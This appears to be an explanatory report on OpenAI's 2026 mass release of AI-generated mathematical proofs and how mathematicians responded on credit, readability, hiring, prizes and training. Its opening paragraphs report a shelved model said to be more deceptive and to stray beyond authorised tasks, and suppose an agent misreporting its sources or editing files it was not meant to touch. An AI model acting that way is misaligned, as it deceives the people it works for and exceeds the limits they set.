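As of December 5, OpenAI had not announced a release of the August 28 model or said that any of its products, including GPT-6.2 Astra, was that model.

Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had decided to drop the planned October launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI has not publicly connected GPT-6.1 Astra with the August 28 model.

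These faults would matter to mathematicians too. Lean can reject a false proof from a deceptive model, but it can't stop an agent from misreporting which papers it used or changing files it wasn't supposed to touch.

Stricter standards for release can also widen the gap in access. A company that decides a model is not ready for the public may still run it internally, where staff can watch it more closely. Unless the company also limits internal use, extra safety work prolongs the period in which only its staff can try the model on open problems.

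OpenAI could let mathematicians use the model under supervision before a general release. Mathematicians could submit problems, and OpenAI's staff could screen the requests for cryptographic risks and run the model on the company's own computers. Sébastien Bubeck says he considered giving Buckmaster and Alpöge access to the internal model in September. Supervised access would need rules about whose problems come first and whether OpenAI's staff may work on problems others submit.

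## Does mass release of AI proofs help or harm mathematics?

The October release settled questions that some specialists had worked on for decades, but it also gave them hundreds of badly written papers to read. Its effect on careers and training is harder to judge, because the evidence so far is mostly predictions and anecdotes.

### "A demonstration of power"

The Association for Human Mathematics responded the next day that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that releasing over 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics and urged mathematicians and the public to be sceptical of this way of publishing.

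AHM's best argument is about who decides what counts as progress. Mathematicians judge progress partly from the history of their field. A company that picks thousands of problems and publishes whatever its model solves may not know which ones mathematicians were using to develop new methods. But AHM is written as if mathematicians agreed about this, when many of them wanted the answers.

Huiberts (2026) argued in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation, including which steps are new. OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 files, left out code it had promised, and wrote proofs that she found "fiendishly hard to parse". She also argued that experts would soon have found similar results anyway. Some ChatGPT users already had, and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published. An expert who gets a proof from a model takes on the duty to explain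 it, and Huiberts objected that OpenAI had neglected this duty and prevented its own customers from taking it on.

Later events partly support her on timing. Within two months, Anthropic had proved more about the zeta function than OpenAI had in its October theorem. But Anthropic's proof also came from an internal model, so it does not show that people with ordinary accounts would have found a proof. Customers can still publish a better explanation of a result that OpenAI proved before them, but they have lost the credit for being first.

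Calegari called October 6 a watershed, and Huiberts denied that it was one. They disagree less than it seems, because he was describing what AI can now do, while she was describing the quality of what OpenAI published, and he disliked the writing as much as she did.

*Why are we even doing all this?*, a satire by the physicist Rikab Gambhir (2026), describes the release as a list of "highly obscure barely-readable facts" that OpenAI compiled to generate hype before selling shares. It also compares the release to the library in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which contains every possible book, so the true ones are lost among the nonsense. The comparison is unfair to the results with a Lean proof, because software has checked those proofs and Borges's librarians had no such checker. But Lean only checks whether a proof is correct, so readers still have to decide which of the true theorems deserve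 a month of study.

Some of this anger may be more about OpenAI's conduct than about AI itself. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026), posted the day before the release, described the tone of mathematicians' responses to AI on two leading blogs as "generally positive and encouraging".

### The people who wanted answers

Aaronson had wanted to know since 1998 how far a quantum computer can reduce the number of times an algorithm has to look at its input. For a large class of yes-or-no questions, an ordinary algorithm that can toss coins needs at most the quantum number of looks raised to a fixed power. In 1998, specialists knew only that this exponent was between 2 and 6, so if a quantum algorithm needed 10 looks, an ordinary one might need anything from 100 to a million in the worst case. They later narrowed the exponent to between 3 and 4, or 1,000 to 10,000 looks. The model found examples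 where the exponent comes close to 4, and Aaronson wrote that this "finally closes that story".

The release also included an answer to a question that Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any quantum operation if it could consult the right table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it could, though most specialists had expected the opposite. The proof gives no efficient way to build the table, so specialists still have an obvious next problem to work on.

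Dana Moshkovitz had mixed feelings about losing the problem she had worked on for most of her career. But she told Aaronson that mathematics could become "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas", which AI could help check and carry out.

This attitude is easier for people with permanent jobs to take. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), who had used AI to prove theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes, called it a fantastic tool for himself "at this stage in my career".

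An answer can also create work. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, compared this work to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that someone has to make up for later. He argued that getting useful answers requires understanding, because people who lack it don't know which questions to ask. AI could do some of the later work itself, as when Astra helped Moshkovitz read the Unique Games manuscript, but she still had to understand it herself.

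Nestor Guillen thought mathematicians should take pride in AI's new ideas. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) treats a language model as a cultural technology, a way for people to use what others have accumulated. On this view, a proof from a language model is partly the work of the generations who wrote the literature. This pride would be easier to feel if OpenAI's manuscripts always named the people whose ideas they use.

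### Could mathematics run out of good problems?

Hugo Duminil-Copin studies percolation, or how connected paths form in random networks. Calegari quotes his reaction to finding that the release had touched every major open problem he had ever mentioned publicly. He had expected a few of them, but "Not all at once. Not with such nonchalance."

Tao had warned in September that AI was using up good problems faster than people could replace them. He compared the shortage to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean, because there are infinitely many questions but few are fruitful. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but nobody would learn much from the answer. A fruitful problem has to be hard enough to require a new idea but easy enough that people can make progress, and it should connect to other questions.

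Calegari's reply to Duminil-Copin draws on the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for it in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, although one difficult case took another two decades. Completing the classification led most mathematicians to turn to other subjects, even though rich questions remained, such as why a huge and exceptional group called the Monster exists. Calegari wants people to pursue the lines of inquiry that a quick solution bypassed, and departments to hire those who do.

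He also pointed out that the release hardly addressed the central problems of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. He wrote that even a complete solution would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

The precedent supports both Calegari's hope and Duminil-Copin's worry, because the good questions survived but many mathematicians left the field. Group theorists in the 1980s could at least move to another field with famous problems, whereas someone who leaves percolation theory now may find that AI is solving problems in the next field too.

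### When proofs were scarce

In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech three days after the release, Tao (2026) argued that mathematicians had built their profession on the scarcity of proofs. Solving an open problem was rare and usually took great expertise, so they organised their institutions and incentives around it. Proofs are also easy to check objectively and store digitally, and there is a large literature to train models on, so AI companies worked on mathematics before many other subjects. Proofs are now becoming abundant, and increasingly often the person who prompts the model needs no special expertise.

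Tao called problem-solving a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. The proxy worked well while proofs were scarce, but he thinks that pursuing it alone now does active harm. In September, he had explained that mathematicians often explore playfully, then describe their work to funders as an effort to solve a particular problem. This "polite fiction" did no damage as long as solving the problem required the exploration. But an AI system can solve the problem without the insights, collaborations and new questions that people would have gained on the way.

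The argument implies that a correct theorem can stop being good evidence of its author's ability, which is a problem for anyone who judges mathematicians by their theorems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of job applicants are deep thinkers, and that half of the deep thinkers have proved a major theorem, compared with 2% of the others. About 74% of the applicants with a major theorem are then deep thinkers. If AI raises the two rates to 90% and 80%, that figure falls to 11%, barely above the 10% that a committee would get by choosing at random.

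A theorem would still be good evidence if AI systems had tried to prove it and failed. Tao noted that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous amounts of computing. But outsiders struggle to tell which problems are hard for AI, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies don't disclose their negative results, as Tao complained in September. OpenAI has since published the number of problems its model tried, but not a list of those it failed to solve.

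The old measure had critics before AI weakened it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis wrote that mathematicians gave the best jobs to whoever proved the hardest theorems, gave no credit for good definitions, and counted explanatory writing against a candidate. If he is right, AI is undermining a measure that already neglected much of what mathematicians value, though committees still need something to replace it.

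### Hiring, prizes and doctoral students

In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose judging people by sustained conversation. They want departments to rely more on talks, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. A candidate who doesn't understand a proof will soon struggle to answer questions about it.

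A department with 300 applicants would need 300 hours to talk to each of them for an hour. These conversations could also favour confident speakers and people with good connections, whereas a strong paper has sometimes let an unknown mathematician from a small university compete with them.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), by the creator of the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs used to earn. Committees would disagree about which explanations are best, since no software can check them as Lean checks proofs. By Tao's reasoning, though, the lack of a checker makes it harder to train AI to explain well, so a good explanation may remain evidence of human understanding for longer.

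Prize committees would have to decide whether to reward whoever posed the problem, whoever prompted the model or whoever made the proof understandable. Because a good question or explanation can take decades to recognise, lifetime awards suit such work better than the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians under 40.

*Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) suggests that mathematicians may have tied the worth of their work too closely to results and displays of ability. That idea may comfort professors, but doctoral students still have to convince someone to hire them, so they have the least time to wait for the profession to decide what it values.

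*AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) gives some early evidence of how students feel. The day after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, a student came to Ranade's office hours at Berkeley to talk about it and said "I really need some therapy". In late October, another told her that they no longer felt like making any effort because the models could do everything with a prompt. Two students of one teacher don't show how common the feeling is or whether it makes people leave mathematics.

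Forecasts for students range widely. In a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost". Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, expects scientific output to rise spectacularly at first in either a golden age or a dark age, so a surge in new theorems would not show which had begun.

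In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) expects mathematics to need more people. He recalls fellow students who gave up on research because the best students understood new ideas so much faster. He thinks everyone will now learn how it feels to be unable to keep up, and that AI is already producing beautiful new ideas for people to understand. By his argument, there is plenty of useful work to do, but somebody would have to pay for it.

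### What has happened so far?

| Subject | Documented by early December | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People have explained or simplified a few famous proofs | Most of the other proofs will find readers |
| New research | A few papers build on the results | Good problems will run out, or AI will open up new subjects |
| Openness | Rumours led two groups to publish earlier than they wanted | Mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas |
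| Students | Teachers such as Ranade report lost motivation | Fewer people will train for research |
| Careers | Mathematicians have proposed new criteria | Departments and prize committees will adopt them |

The best-documented human work is on results outside the October release. Mathematicians have simplified the Navier–Stokes proof from September and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from later in October. Both were among the most famous AI results of the year, so they provide little evidence about what happens to an ordinary manuscript.

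An AI system produced perhaps the most striking sequel to the October release. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows in the usual way takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in the 1960s, and by 2026 others had brought it down to about 2.37. OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that, seven weeks later, OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying tables with 1,000 rows takes about 1 billion steps with an exponent of 3, 260 million with 2.81, 13 million with 2.37 and 5.6 million with 2.25.

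Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He had doubted it, but never expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The October theorem therefore led to further progress. It is also an example of what Duminil-Copin feared, since the model left a question open and OpenAI's AI answered it before people could.

Nobody appears to have measured how much time specialists spend reading the manuscripts. The available accounts describe people who struggled or gave up, but people who read a paper without trouble have less reason to talk to a journalist. Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put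 it "straight into the bin".

Most of the meetings with a public record have been about the profession, not individual proofs. At MIT, Tristan Buckmaster and three other mathematicians discussed research norms and the prospects of "AI vegans", who prefer to work without AI (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). Dutch mathematicians planned a December 4 discussion of a draft national strategy, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), which builds on Tao's argument about scarcity. Seminars on particular proofs are usually informal, so many may have gone unrecorded.

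### What could universities change?

Mathematicians held two meetings at Harvard in the autumn. The first, on September 17–18, was about doctoral programmes. According to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026), the 24 participants included Advisory Group members Melanie Matchett Wood and Ravi Vakil, and a panel of graduate students and postdocs also spoke.

Thirty-two mathematicians attended the second meeting, on October 22–23. They formed working groups on collaboration with AI companies, evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools and formalisation. Harvard CMSA reported that theorems had been the main measure of achievement for decades but could no longer capture all the work the field needs. The participants wanted hiring committees to give credit for readable accounts of AI proofs, new questions, formalisation and the upkeep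 of shared projects. Applicants might submit explanatory videos, for example.

They also recommended that a paper cite whichever account of a result will help its readers most. People who write clear explanations would then earn citations, which committees already count. But if papers stop citing the original source too, it will be harder to trace an idea to the person who had it first. Critics had the same complaint about OpenAI's papers.

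The participants called on universities and funders to prioritise the training of students and early-career mathematicians. They suggested internships and easier movement between universities, industry and government, which would help students who cannot find an academic post. They also wanted specialists in each subject to guide the building and upkeep of reusable libraries for formal proof. An AI system can formalise a theorem with definitions that suit only that proof, so the next person has to start again.

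Departments don't have to follow this advice, and the participants conceded that it may mean more work for staff at first. The transition is also risky for applicants, because someone who spends two years turning an AI proof into a readable paper may do badly at a department that hasn't adopted the new criteria and still counts theorems.

Marco Trombetti's ProofForum, which he proposed before the October release, could make the work of checking and explaining AI proofs easier to recognise. He wants the site to record separately who generated a proof, who checked it and who made it understandable. He calls the last of these "humanization" and considers it a real intellectual contribution to turn fifty pages of AI text into a clear five-page argument. He worries that graduate students will struggle to learn a subject like group theory if its newest arguments exist mainly as enormous formal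 proofs. Another registry, Palomar, already records mathematics that Lean has verified.

He also hopes the forum will reduce wasted computing. Several research groups may spend money on the same problem and rediscover the same argument, so it would help them to check first what others had tried and what had failed. The forum would supply some of the information about failures that Tao found missing, but only if people post their unsuccessful attempts, and hiring committees give them little reason to do so.
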